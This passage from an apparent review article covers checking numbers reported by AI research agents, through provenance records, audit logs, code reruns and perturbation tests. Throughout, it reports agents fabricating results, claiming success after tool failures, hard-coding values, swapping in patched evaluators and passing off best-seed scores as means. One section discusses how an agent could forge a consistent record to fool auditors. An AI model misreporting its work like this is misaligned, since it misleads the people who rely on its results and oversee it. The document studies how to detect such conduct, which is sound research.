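| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 113 | 75.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 729 | 62.8% | 0.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 1,950 | 17.3% | 6.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 11 | 1,746 | 16.7% | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 1,206 | 13.8% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14 | 3,301 | 11.5% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 | 1,820 | 8.6% | 6.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 1,563 | 8.2% | 4.3% |
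| Claude Fable 5 | 12 | 2,149 | 7.8% | 3.2% |

OpenAI's two agents are far ahead of the rest, although Astra's figure comes from only four papers with an average of 28 numbers each, compared with 236 per paper for Claude Opus 5.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's agents report more traceable numbers, and that this is not because their files are easier for the checker to read. Their evidence is that the checker certified 50% of Sol's traceable numbers in the labelled sample and 49% of the other agents'. This comparison is weaker than it looks because they had aimed to fill about 40% of the sample with certified numbers, which pushes the rates for all agents toward the same figure.

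The checker certified three-quarters of Astra's numbers, so it must find a much larger share of the traceable numbers in Astra's papers than the one-third it finds overall. The table therefore probably exaggerates how much the agents differ in traceability. The hand labels also suggest this, because about 69% of the results in the second labelled sample were traceable, even though it had one paper from Sol and seven from agents in the lower part of the table.

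Claude Opus 5.5 is the hardest case to explain. The benchmark's LLM judge rated its integrity about as highly as Sol's, and 99% of its reported values appear in its result files. But the checker certified only 14% of those values, about the same share as for agents the judge rated much lower.

One possible explanation is that the judge tests only a few numbers per paper, and Opus 5.5 gets its headline numbers right while the rest are harder to trace. Alfaqeeh and colleagues favour this explanation but call it a hypothesis. They read 14 of the uncertified numbers and found that the agent had computed some while writing and never saved them. Others were traceable but appeared in sentences crowded with numbers, which are known to lower the context score. If most of the uncertified numbers are in such sentences, the low share reflects the agent's prose style, and the judge may have been right.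 Testing this would require a larger hand-labelled sample from this agent.

### Beyond a matching result

A certified number can be traced to a recorded result, but that result may be out of date, hard-coded or produced by faulty code. Some of these faults show up only in the code. *Beyond the Text* describes a program called ReAgent, which uses a language model to list a report's claims, including the method, dataset, metric, settings and result. It then finds the code that should implement each claim and runs it. According to the report in one repository, a particular way of adding features to the data reduced the error from 0.1829 to 0.1539, but the evaluation code used a different technique. A search of the results files would not reveal this, because the fault is in how the report explains the numbers. In eight repositories, the code reproduced the reported metrics but did not match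 the report or had a similar fault. ReAgent flagged seven of them by reading the code.

Within a single project, a script can also compare reported numbers directly with the result files instead of guessing their source from the wording. *Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill* (2026), a case study of an agent-run statistics project, describes a script that checked 77 quantitative claims in the report this way, value by value, and all 77 matched. A separate check compared the manuscript with the project's notes to look for numbers that later runs had replaced.

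A script like this can specify exactly what each number should equal. For the classifier, one line could average the five saved accuracies, get 82.6 and reject the 84.2. But whoever writes the line has to know what the number is supposed to represent. If the agent writes it and still treats 84.2 as the mean, it may compare the report with the fifth seed's file, and the wrong number will pass.

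## What should an agent record so that every number can be traced?

The checker built by Alfaqeeh and colleagues has to infer a number's source from the words around it, and it leaves most numbers undecided. Recording the source during the work makes this inference unnecessary. When a run finishes, the agent, or the program that executes its commands, can record which code and data produced the result. The report can then cite that record so an auditor can look up the source.

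### The record for one number

*Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) describes a writing system in which a person approves the evidence and the claims. The paper lists what a reported number should trace back to, including code versions, data hashes, seeds, configuration files, logs and outputs. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and changing even one character of the file changes the hash. The table gives a minimum record for the fifth run of the classifier.

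| Item | Entry for the fifth run | What it lets an auditor rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Code version | A commit, which identifies one saved version of the files | Someone edited the training script or the evaluator after the run |
| Data hash | Hashes of the training and test files | The run used a different test set, or an older version of it |
| Settings | A copy of the configuration file | The run used other settings than the paper describes |
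| Seed | 5 | The score belongs to one of the other four runs |
| Environment | Software versions, environment variables, hardware | A difference on rerunning comes from the machine |
| Command | The full line that started the run | The agent ran another script, or only part of the test |
| Output location | The results file and the field "accuracy" | The value matches by chance, or comes from a neighbouring field |

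Some of these items would have settled cases described earlier. A record of the environment would have immediately shown why the processor-placement paper's result fell from 26.26 to 22.34 when the code was rerun. A program could find an out-of-date accuracy in an abstract because the number would still be linked to the old test file's hash.

The agent has to make the record at the time of the run. If it hashes a file only when writing the paper, the file may no longer be the one that the run used.

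Each reported number needs its own record, which lists the runs that went into it and the operation that combined them. If an agent reports "84.2% accuracy, mean of five seeds" when 84.2% is the accuracy of the fifth run alone, a program can use this record to recompute the mean and reject the number. A complete record of the fifth run isn't enough to justify the claim, because the claim is about all five runs. An auditor also needs the records of any runs the agent discarded.

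### A common vocabulary

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes web standards, has a general model for such records called PROV. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains that PROV uses entities, activities and agents to describe how a system produced an output. Entities are things such as files, and activities are the processes that use or create them. In PROV, an agent is whoever or whatever is responsible for an activity, such as a person or a program.

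In the classifier example, the training run is an activity that used one entity, the test file, and generated another, the results file. The AI model that launched the run is an agent. Many such statements form a graph that leads from the report back to the data.

PROV records what a report came from but doesn't show whether the evidence supports it. The classifier report did come from the five results files, so a PROV graph linking them would be correct even though the report's sentence is false. Rasheed and colleagues want records that also link each claim to its evidence. They propose measuring how many claims have such links, whether the linked evidence supports them, whether contradictions are visible, and how much effort a check takes.

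*Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* proposes giving each claim its own record, which names the evidence, the field that was read and the value found there. In one example, a draft reports 87.4 but the metrics file contains 84.7. The checking program adds an entry with the failed verdict, both values and its own version number. A reviewer can then list all the failed claims without reading thousands of model calls.

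These records go into an append-only log, where programs can add entries but not change or delete them. A correction is added as a new entry, so the mistake stays visible. Rejected candidates also stay visible, which readers need to judge how selective a result is. If a laboratory withholds a private file, the log still shows that the file existed, so a reviewer can distinguish withheld evidence from missing evidence. The proposal suggests ways to test the format, such as timing reviewers with and without it, but reports no results.

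*Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill*, the case study whose script checked 77 claims, used a simpler record of this kind. The project's history was a set of text files under version control, with comments that agents could add to but not rewrite. Only managing agents could change the record, while the agents that wrote and reviewed code returned their results to a manager. When a review failed, the manager deleted the intermediate files it invalidated. Deleting these files keeps outdated numbers out of the paper, but it also removes evidence of what the agents tried, unless version control has a copy.

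### Citing a log line for every number

Google's Chain-of-Evidence standard specifies what kind of evidence each claim needs. Meng and colleagues apply it to four types of claim:

- A citation must refer to a real work, and the paper must describe that work correctly.
- A number must trace to a recorded output, such as a line in a log.
- A description of a method must match the code.
- A conclusion must follow from other claims that have evidence.

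Meng and Pfister divide the standard into completeness, meaning every claim has a link to evidence, and correctness, meaning the evidence supports the claim. A link from the classifier's 84.2 to the fifth seed's log line would satisfy completeness but not correctness.

Google built a research agent called ScientistOne to meet this standard. The system compiles its evaluator's outputs into a read-only record. It also drafts notes in which every factual claim is tagged with its source. A program confirms that each source exists and that the main score equals the best run's score. A further step looks for faults that fixed rules can't find, such as exaggerated claims and unfair baselines. The system revises the notes and repeats both checks until the notes stop improving, then writes the paper from them.

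A model can introduce new errors while writing, for example when it rounds a number or paraphrases a result, so a component called the Claim Verifier also checks the draft. Each sentence with a number carries a tag that points to one line of the experimental log. The verifier extracts both numbers and accepts the claim if they are within 5% of each other.

Across 15 papers, the verifier extracted 639 numbers and accepted 627 (98.1%). Most of the 12 failures were extraction errors. For example, the verifier treated the memory size in "80GB GPU" as an experimental result and read the subscript *k* − 1 in a formula as the number −1. Meng and colleagues inspected the failures and found at most four real mismatches, which they say raises the rate to about 99%.

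That figure counts all 627 accepted numbers as correct, but a 5% tolerance is wide. The classifier's 84.2 is only 1.9% away from 82.6, so the verifier would accept the false mean even if the sentence cited the log line with the true one. It would also accept a citation to any of the other seeds, or to the baseline's 81.0, which is about 4% away. When two methods have similar scores, a number from one can pass the check with a citation to the other.

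A percentage tolerance is much stricter for small differences. If the log recorded the classifier's true gain over the baseline, 1.6 points, the verifier would reject the reported gain of 3.2 points because it is twice as large.

The checker by Alfaqeeh and colleagues requires the log value to round to the reported number. This rule would fix the problem with 82.6, but it would not help if the sentence cited the fifth seed's line, where the value is exactly 84.2. The rule compares only the two numbers and does not test whether the cited value is a "mean of five seeds".

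The 98.1% is also partly due to the system's design, because ScientistOne uses the same verifier to correct its drafts before it finishes a paper. Its last step then removes the tags that record which log line a number came from, so a reader who receives only the finished paper can't trace the number.

### Allowing only tools to create results

DREAMS, a system that runs materials simulations autonomously, restricts where a result can come from. University of Michigan's *Transparency, Provenance, and Trustworthiness* describes five recurring failures in an early version:

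- The agent invented a final result.
- It invented inputs for later steps.
- It did calculations in its own text instead of using a tool.
- It reported success when a tool had reported failure.
- It reused a result that was no longer valid.

In the redesigned system, only a tool call can create a result. The software stores the value with the tool's name, the settings, and references to any earlier results it came from. The agent must also give a reason for each setting and say which study the call belongs to.

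People can mark the settings that most affect the answer. The agent can set these only by citing an earlier result, and a program confirms that the cited result exists and has the same value. For calculations, the agent must use tools that require the source passage for each number and compare the number with it. A supervisor lists in advance the results the report must include, so the agent can't leave out an inconvenient one.

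Recording which earlier results each number was computed from would help with the classifier. A real mean of five seeds comes from an averaging step that refers to five runs, but the 84.2 comes from a single training run. A program checking whether 84.2 is a mean of five could reject it by counting the references.

A citation can have the right value and still make no sense, so DREAMS also uses an LLM judge. During development, the judge flagged a value that the agent had cited to an input file instead of the output file that computed it. The developers tested five models as the judge on 145 constructed cases, 83 fake and 62 legitimate. Claude Fable 5 approved three fakes and flagged one legitimate case, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 approved one fake and flagged ten legitimate cases.

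These rates may be too favourable because the developers also used the cases to tune the judge's rules. The test also doesn't measure how often real DREAMS reports contain false numbers. According to the University of Michigan, the safeguards are still in development and are not part of the published paper on DREAMS. They seem to add little computation, since the judge used only about 10% of the tokens (the units of text that models process) in one run.

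### Checking citations with code

CrossAudit is a system for auditing work written by language models. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) gives the system's rule for scientific results as "the model names its evidence, and code verifies it". The model that writes the report annotates each number with a file and a quoted passage, and a program checks that the file contains the passage. Other programs check that quantities have units and that every input exists at the cited version.

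A language model from a different company than the writer's then reads the work and can raise further objections. It can't overrule a failed check, because a program computes the final verdict and blocks the work if any check fails.

CrossAudit issues a receipt for work that passes, linking the verdict to the commit it examined and the version of the rules it applied. The receipt also includes a digest, a hash of all the findings. If someone changes a number after the audit, the files no longer match the commit on the receipt. A reader can recompute the digest from the recorded evidence without trusting whoever ran the audit.

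The classifier's 84.2 could pass the number check if the agent quoted the fifth seed's results file, because the program would find the quoted text there. The second model would have to detect that 84.2 is the accuracy of one seed, not a mean.

### Letting a script insert the numbers

In the designs above, a language model writes the number and something else checks it. A script can insert the number instead. Dong used a script for a table of the paper's main results, reading every row from saved records.

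For the classifier, the agent would put a placeholder in the report, and a script would read the five accuracies, average them and insert 82.6. The script could also count the results files and insert the word "five", which would prevent errors like the one in the paper that reported ten seeds when only nine had been run. If the agent reran a seed, rebuilding the report would update the mean everywhere it appears.

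A script can still be wrong. If it takes the maximum of the five scores and inserts it before the word "mean", the report will again give 84.2. But the error is now in code that a reviewer can read, whereas a number typed into prose doesn't show how it was produced. The macros that many agents already use have this advantage only if a program computed the stored value. Dong did not measure how many errors the method prevents.

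### Do better records make claims easier to check?

Most of the results so far show how a system performs on its own check. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the records that different research agents leave behind. The paper's own agent, XCIENTIST, works under contracts that specify the baseline, the permitted changes and the files each experiment must produce. Separate validators inspect the outputs before the next stage begins.

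Wang and colleagues audited claims by XCIENTIST and three other agents on three research tasks, with the same audit budget for each. They classified every claim as supported, mismatched with its evidence, or unverifiable from the available records. Adding up their counts for claims about experimental results gives these totals:

| | Claims | Mismatched | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 137 | 1 (1%) | 7 (5%) |
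| Three other agents | 171 | 6 (4%) | 52 (30%) |

Better records mainly helped auditors reach a verdict, since the large difference is in the unverifiable claims. There were too few confirmed mismatches to show that XCIENTIST's claims were also more accurate. The comparison has weaknesses, since XCIENTIST's developers ran the audit and each agent made different claims, some of which may have been easier to support.

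The evidence for the other designs is narrower:

| Design | Status | What its developers measured |
|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne (Meng and colleagues) | Working prototype | 627 of 639 numbers within 5% of the cited log line |
| CrossAudit (Dong) | Working system | Detection of deliberately planted faults |
| DREAMS (University of Michigan) | Safeguards in development | The judge's verdicts on 145 constructed cases |
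| Project record (*Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill*) | Used in one project | 77 of 77 claims matched the result files |
| Paper Pilot (Jha and colleagues) | Working prompt for language models | Fabricated citations; only preliminary tests on numbers |
| Claim-aware event log (*Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*) | Proposal | Nothing yet |

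### What if the agent falsifies the record?

The main objection is that an agent that writes its own record can write a false but consistent one. In the classifier example, the agent could invent five log lines that average 84.2, save the same values as results and cite them correctly. Every link would work and every value would match. Dong planted errors of this kind, and CrossAudit's fixed checks caught none of them.

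The hand labels of Alfaqeeh and colleagues and the integrity checks of Lee and colleagues suggest that such forgery is much rarer than carelessness, and an honest record would help with most careless errors. But both studies relied on files the agents left behind, so they could easily have missed a consistent forgery.

Logs are harder to forge if they are written by the execution system, the program that runs the agent's commands. It can record each command and its output without the agent's involvement. DREAMS similarly lets only its tools register results. The protection is strongest when the tools are fixed, as with a standard simulation program. A general coding agent writes its own programs, so it can still hard-code a result, and the execution system will log that output accurately. The log therefore needs to include the program too, so that an auditor can read it.

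The agent must also be unable to change the log afterward. ScientistOne's read-only record of evaluator outputs is meant to prevent this. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* suggests digital signatures and hash chains, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before it. Changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. An agent that controls the whole log could recompute all the later hashes, though, so someone else needs to keep a copy of the latest hash. Version control has the same weakness, since an agent with full access can rewrite a project's history unless there is a copy elsewhere.

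Rerunning the code tests the record against results that the agent did not write. If the agent invented the five log lines, training the classifier again with the same seeds should give a mean near 82.6 and show that the lines are false. But the auditor needs the right code, data, settings and environment. Without them, a different result could mean either that the log is false or that the auditor ran something else.

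## What does running the code again show?

Rerunning the code can expose a false value even when the log, the results file and the report all agree on it. Dong planted one fault in each of 74 small scientific reports, which came with a program, a run log and a results file. In 25 of them, the log, the results and the report all gave the same false value. Rerunning the programs exposed 70 of the 74 faults, including at least 21 of those 25.

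Those programs were short, and before Dong altered them, they reproduced their logs byte for byte. Most research code is messier, and rerunning it often gives a slightly different number even when the original was reported honestly. An auditor therefore has to control the conditions of the rerun and decide how large a difference to accept.

### Setting up the rerun

The auditor starts with a clean machine or container (an isolated software environment) and copies in only the submitted files, because leftovers from the agent's session could hide a missing file or setting. The auditor then installs the recorded software versions and moves the old results elsewhere, because a script that finds an existing results file may load it instead of recomputing the results.

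The evaluator should come from whoever set the task, since the agent may have changed its copy. If the agent wrote the only evaluator, the auditor has to read it.

Finally, the auditor runs everything several times and computes the quantity named in the report. For the classifier, the auditor trains with all five seeds and averages the scores. Rerunning only the fifth seed would give 84.2 again and seem to confirm the report.

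Meng and colleagues checked scores in a similar way when they audited five research agents. A language model extracted the main score from each paper, and the auditors reran the submitted solution on the benchmark's own evaluator. They ran each evaluator five times to measure its noise and used a fixed numerical rule to decide whether the rerun score matched the paper's.

### Why identical code gives different numbers

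The most familiar cause of different results between runs is a missing random seed. In a transaction-scheduling task that Meng and colleagues used, unseeded randomness changed scores by 2–3%.

Fixing the seed doesn't always make a rerun give the same result, because computers round their results and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language models. BF16 can represent 1 and about 1.0078 but nothing in between. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first and then 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and then adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

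Graphics processors split long sums into parts. The order in which they add the parts can change with the type and number of processors and with the batch size, the number of inputs handled together.

In most programs this affects only the last digits, but a language model can amplify it. The model writes one token at a time, and at temperature zero it always picks the most probable one. Yuan and colleagues show a case where, in one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once one word differs, everything after it can differ too.

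One study tested four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. On a 2024 mathematics contest with 30 problems, the accuracy of one small reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation was zero. The contest exaggerates the effect because each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. On a larger set of mathematics problems, the same model varied by about one point. All four models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to the largest models.

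Users of a hosted model can't control the batch size, which depends on how many other people are sending requests. Willison (2025) reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, identified changing batch sizes as the main reason hosted models give varying answers. *The Unseen Variable* describes the company's demonstration, in which a large Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. When the software kept the order of addition fixed, all 1,000 were identical. This fix slows the model down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives an average slowdown of about 34% for its version, compared with 61.5% for the original.

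None of these fixes help if the provider has updated or withdrawn the model since the original run. The auditor can then rescore the saved responses, but can't generate them again.

Library updates cause similar problems when a new version changes a default or drops a function. Some scores also depend directly on the hardware. Meng and colleagues had to leave one of their five tasks out of the score comparison because its scoring formula includes execution time.

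The variation is harder to contain for an agent's benchmark score, since an agent makes many decisions in a row. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. A single-run score could shift by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero, so a reported improvement of two or three points may be noise.

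Individual results can also vary between runs even when the average is stable. In *AgentLens* (2026), five runs of one coding agent had a mean of 67.28 and a standard deviation of only 0.94, but 16 of the 32 test points passed in some runs and failed in others. On one expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

The machine's resources also affect the result, because an agent that runs out of memory or time fails the task. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that differences in resources can change scores by more than the gap between leading models. In Anthropic's experiments on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, scores under the most and least generous set-ups differed by 6 points. Terminal-Bench's maintainers recalibrated the time, processor and memory limits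 in version 4.0 to reduce this noise.

### How close is close enough?

Meng and colleagues accept a reported score if its relative difference from the rerun is no larger than

max(1%, 3σ / |mean|)

where the mean and the standard deviation σ come from the five evaluator runs. If those runs average 3,000 with a standard deviation of 25, the tolerance is 3 × 25 / 3,000, or 2.5%. If the evaluator always gives the same score, the 1% minimum applies.

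Normally distributed noise exceeds three standard deviations only about three times in 1,000. But five runs give only a rough estimate of σ, and with so few runs about one honestly reported score in 20 would fall outside the 3σ limit. If a score narrowly fails, more runs are therefore needed before anyone makes an accusation.

The rule also depends on measuring the right kind of noise. The classifier's evaluator counts matching labels, so scoring the same predictions again gives exactly the same accuracy and σ is zero. So the tolerance is 1%, and the false mean of 84.2 fails because it is 1.9% above the true mean of 82.6. If an auditor instead took σ from the spread between the five seeds, which is 1.08, the tolerance would be 3 × 1.08 / 82.6, or 3.9%, and the false mean would pass.

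The spread between seeds shows how much training runs differ. The report's claim is about the mean of five particular runs, and repeating them with the same seeds should give nearly the same mean.

An auditor who doesn't have the original seeds faces this problem in practice. The difference between two means, each from five independent runs, has a standard deviation of 1.08 × √(2/5), or about 0.69 points.

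| What the auditor repeats | σ | Tolerance | Verdict on 84.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring of the same predictions | 0 | 1% | Rejected |
| Nothing; σ taken from the spread between seeds | 1.08 | 3.9% | Accepted |
| Training with five new seeds | 0.69 | 2.5% | Accepted |

The tolerance in the last row is reasonable for that comparison, but it is too wide to catch the error. Even if the new runs also averaged 82.6, the auditor would need about 24 of them to reject 84.2 under the 3σ rule. Five reruns are enough with the original seeds, which is a good reason to record the seeds.

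Numbers near zero need separate treatment. Dong compared outputs with np.allclose, a function in the Python library NumPy. By default, it accepts a value *a* against a reference *b* if

|a − b| ≤ 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁵ × |b|

For an accuracy of 82.6, this allows a difference of less than 0.001. Near zero, the second term is negligible, so the fixed 10⁻⁸ sets the tolerance. If a program outputs 2 × 10⁻¹² and the report gives 2 × 10⁻⁹, the reported value is 1,000 times too large, but the function accepts it because the difference is below 10⁻⁸. The four faults that re-execution missed in Dong's study were all changes to near-zero outputs that fell within this fixed allowance.

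Without the fixed term, the test would be purely relative and could reject a genuine result. If the exact answer is zero, for example, rounding might leave 1 × 10⁻¹⁷ in one run and 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ in the next, which differ by a factor of three. The auditor has to choose the fixed term based on how small a difference matters for the quantity being checked.

### The scores of five research agents

In the audit by Meng and colleagues, every agent used Gemini 3.1 Pro as its underlying model and wrote three papers on each of five computer-systems problems. Excluding the problem that depends on execution time left 12 papers per agent.

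| Agent | Scores that matched | Causes of the failures |
|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | Score taken from another experiment (4), tuning that depended on an environment variable (2), a different metric (1) |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | Missing modules, a different evaluator, unseeded randomness |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | Differences of 1–4%, one paper without any score |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | A cost presented as a score where higher is better |
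| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | None |

Not all of these 18 failures mean that the reported number was false. AutoResearchClaw splits its programs across several files, and five of its 15 submissions crashed because they lacked modules that the main program needed. The original scores may have been correct, but nobody could reproduce them from the submitted code. For a task on the cost of moving data between clouds, the same agent had used a patched copy of the evaluator, and the official evaluator gave the same solution a different score.

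The four misplaced scores from AI Scientist-v2 are more serious because each came from different code than the solution it was reported for. One paper reports 25.39 for a solution that scored 22.79, and the score in another was 56% off. A rerun shows only that the scores differ, so the auditors had to search the agent's experiment summaries to find where the reported scores came from.

Running the code again also catches numbers that make sense only within the paper. One AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a benchmark with a scale from 0 to 1. The agent had used its own measure for both its result and the baseline, so the paper was internally consistent. The submitted code crashed on the official evaluator.

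Small differences between reported and rerun scores can be informative as a group. Across all five tasks, Meng and colleagues found 13 papers whose reported score differed from the rerun even though both used the same metric. Nine of the gaps were under 5%, small enough to be unreported seed variation, but the reported score was better in all nine. If each gap were equally likely to go either way, all nine would go this way about once in 500 times. Agents that report their best run would produce this pattern. One of the larger gaps went the other way, with a reported score of 12.74 and a rerun score of 26.24.

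ScientistOne's perfect result calls for some caution because Meng and colleagues built the system. Its writing process already requires the main score to match the recorded best run, so it was well prepared for this test. They also adapted the other four agents to the benchmark, which for two of them meant changing 16 to 19 source files, and they acknowledge that the original developers might have got better results. Human reviewers confirmed every failure, but nobody searched systematically for false scores that had passed. With only 12 papers, a perfect record is statistically compatible with a true pass rate as low as about 74%.

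A matching score also doesn't show that a solution followed the task's rules, which the audit tested separately.

### Rebuilding a result from the written method

Running the submitted code again cannot show whether the paper describes it accurately. One AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score of 3,311, and the rerun averaged 3,214, just outside the tolerance. The paper attributed the score to a compact encoding of conflicts and a fast approximate cost model, but the code contained neither and ran the full simulator at every step.

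Someone who writes new code from the method section would probably notice. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can write such code for 48 economics and political science papers. Human teams had already reproduced all 48 with the original code.

A language model first extracted a description of the methods from each paper and removed the numbers from its results tables. An agent received the description, the empty tables and the original data, and wrote Python code to fill in the tables. It was not allowed to see the paper, the original code or the results, because agents in an early version had often copied the results when they could. The researchers also checked for forbidden file access and hard-coded results. A program then compared the completed tables with the originals cell by cell.

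The reproduced regression coefficients had the same sign as the originals in 75% to 91% of cases, depending on the agent. Always guessing "positive" would have been right in 68% of cases. For the best agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 running in the open-source program OpenCode, over 80% of coefficients fell within 1.96 standard errors of the published value. These percentages exclude coefficients that the agent didn't fill in, about 14% of the total for the best agent.

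The 1.96 limit is generous for the same reason as the 3.9% tolerance in the classifier example. A standard error describes how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample, but the agents used the original data. A correct rebuild of most regressions should therefore match to the last printed digit. By that standard, the strongest agents got a little over 40% of coefficients right.

Kohler and colleagues used another language model to trace the mismatches to their causes. It attributed the largest share to the papers, which often left out details the code needed. In one case, the paper didn't specify which value in the data identified Democrats. One agent used 100 and another used 200, the correct value. Human reviewers agreed that 49 of 53 sampled mismatches were meaningful but confirmed only 33 of 49 causes, so the ranking of causes is tentative.

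The agents were also inconsistent. When two of them repeated their work on 20 papers, over 80% of tables stayed within one letter grade, but 25% to 32% of the coefficient comparisons differed by more than 1.96 standard errors between runs.

A failed rebuild is weak evidence against a number, because the agents failed to reproduce many of the results in the 48 papers even though the papers' own code reproduced them. Rebuilds would probably fail more often for papers written by agents, since the most common fault Lee and colleagues found was a mismatch between paper and code. A successful rebuild is much stronger evidence for a number, because it shows that the described method gives the reported result when applied to the data.

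### Can agents do the rerunning?

Rerunning a paper's code takes people hours, much of it spent getting old code to start. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested two coding agents on this job. Its benchmark, SocSci-Repro-Bench, has 221 tasks from 54 papers, and the agents received the data and code but not the paper. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of tasks right and reproduced every tested result in 78.0% of papers. For OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, the figures were 62.1% and 35.8%.

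Much of the gap came from setting up the software. Codex produced no answer for 17.8% of tasks, often because of a missing package or a file path that existed only on the original author's computer. Claude Code solved all of these problems. But about a quarter of the answers Codex did produce were wrong.

Earlier benchmarks gave much lower scores, which Alizadeh and colleagues summarise:

| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | Best score they cite |
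|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench, hardest level | Install and run a paper's code | 19% in 2024, later 51.1% with Claude Opus 4.1 |
| REPRO-Bench | Judge how well a paper's findings reproduce | 36.6% |
| PaperBench | Replicate machine-learning papers | 27%, compared with 41% for human experts |

These scores come from older models and different tasks, so they don't show what current agents can do or how much agents have improved. The scores also depend on which papers were chosen. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) points out that CORE-Bench draws on a repository whose projects are unusually easy to reproduce. Apart from ten deliberately impossible tasks, SocSci-Repro-Bench includes only results that came out the same in three manual runs. Its 93.4% is therefore the success rate when the code works, and doesn't measure how often published code works.

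*ReplicatorBench* (2026) sets a harder problem, replication, in which the agent has to test a published claim without being given the new data.

Ten tasks were impossible because they lacked necessary data or code. Both agents recognised all ten as impossible when they had only the files. When they also had the paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90.0%, because the agents tended to take the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that the code couldn't run. An agent that reruns code for an audit should therefore not see the number under test, and a separate program should compare the agent's result with that number.

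The auditor also needs a list of every change the agent made to get the code running. Correcting a file path is harmless, but an agent that writes a replacement for a missing module has supplied part of the method. The submitted files alone then don't support the reported number, even if the result matches.

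## Does the number change when the data change?

Rerunning the code on the same data can't expose a hard-coded value, because the script prints the same number every time. An auditor can catch it with a perturbation test, by changing the data in a way that has a predictable effect, rerunning the script, and checking whether the number changes as expected.

### Shuffling the labels

Suppose the auditor shuffles the correct labels among the classifier's 1,000 test items. Each class still has 500 labels, but the labels are now unrelated to the items. The classifier can match them only by chance, so its accuracy should fall to about 50%.

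The exact accuracy depends on the shuffle. If the classifier puts half the items in each class, the standard deviation of the accuracy across shuffles is 50 / √999, or about 1.58 percentage points. About 95% of shuffles then give an accuracy between 46.9% and 53.1%.

A script that still prints about 82% isn't scoring the classifier against those labels. It may print a constant, load an old results file, or read the labels from another copy of the test set. The test doesn't show which, so the auditor has to read the code.

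Retraining the classifier after the shuffle also tests for leaked test data. If the training script can read the test labels, the retrained classifier may learn the shuffled labels and score well above 50%.

However, shuffling would not expose the error in the classifier report. All five accuracies are real, so they would all fall to about 50%, including the best seed's.

### Other ways to change the data

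Shuffling destroys the signal in the data. The table compares shuffling with four other changes and gives the mean that a correct script would report for the classifier.

| Kind of change | In the classifier example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy the signal | Shuffle the test labels | About 50% |
| Remove the evidence | Delete the test labels | An error message, or no score |
| Reverse the effect | Swap the two classes in the test labels | 17.4% |
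| Plant a known answer | Replace the five saved accuracies with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 | 30% |
| Change nothing that matters | Reorder the test items along with their labels | 82.6%, as before |

Swapping the two classes in the test labels is a more precise check than shuffling them because the new accuracy can be predicted exactly. Correct predictions become wrong and vice versa, so 82.6% falls to 17.4%. This works only if the training labels stay unchanged, since a classifier retrained on swapped labels would learn them and score about 82.6% again.

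Deleting the labels helps catch scripts that hide a failure. The agent that Chen and colleagues studied generated simulated results after hitting an error, and a script with a similar fallback would report an accuracy even with no labels to compare against.

Planting values can reveal the classifier's error if a script computes the reported mean. A script that averages the planted accuracies returns 30, but one that returns the best seed's accuracy gives 50.

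If a change to the data shouldn't affect the result but does, that indicates a fault. For example, an evaluator that scores only the first 100 rows will usually give a different accuracy after the auditor reorders the rows. Similarly, a program that computes travel times should give the same times whether its input file lists distances in kilometres or miles, as long as the file states the unit.

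### Reading the code for hard-coded results

Perturbation tests need code that runs, and repeating a long computation can take a lot of compute. The alternative is to read the code. Kohler and colleagues did this for the agents that rebuilt social-science results from written methods. They gave GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, all the Python scripts from each run and had it look for numbers in the code that were output as statistical results but not computed from the dataset.

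The reviewing model classified 293 runs as clean and 42, or one in eight, as not clean. The clean runs matched the published results better, with a mean grade of 3.03 against 2.55 on a scale where 5 is an A. This is unsurprising. The agents could not see the published results, so a typed-in value would match only if the agent guessed or remembered it. The 42 may include false alarms, because the same model flagged too many runs when it reviewed them for forbidden file access.

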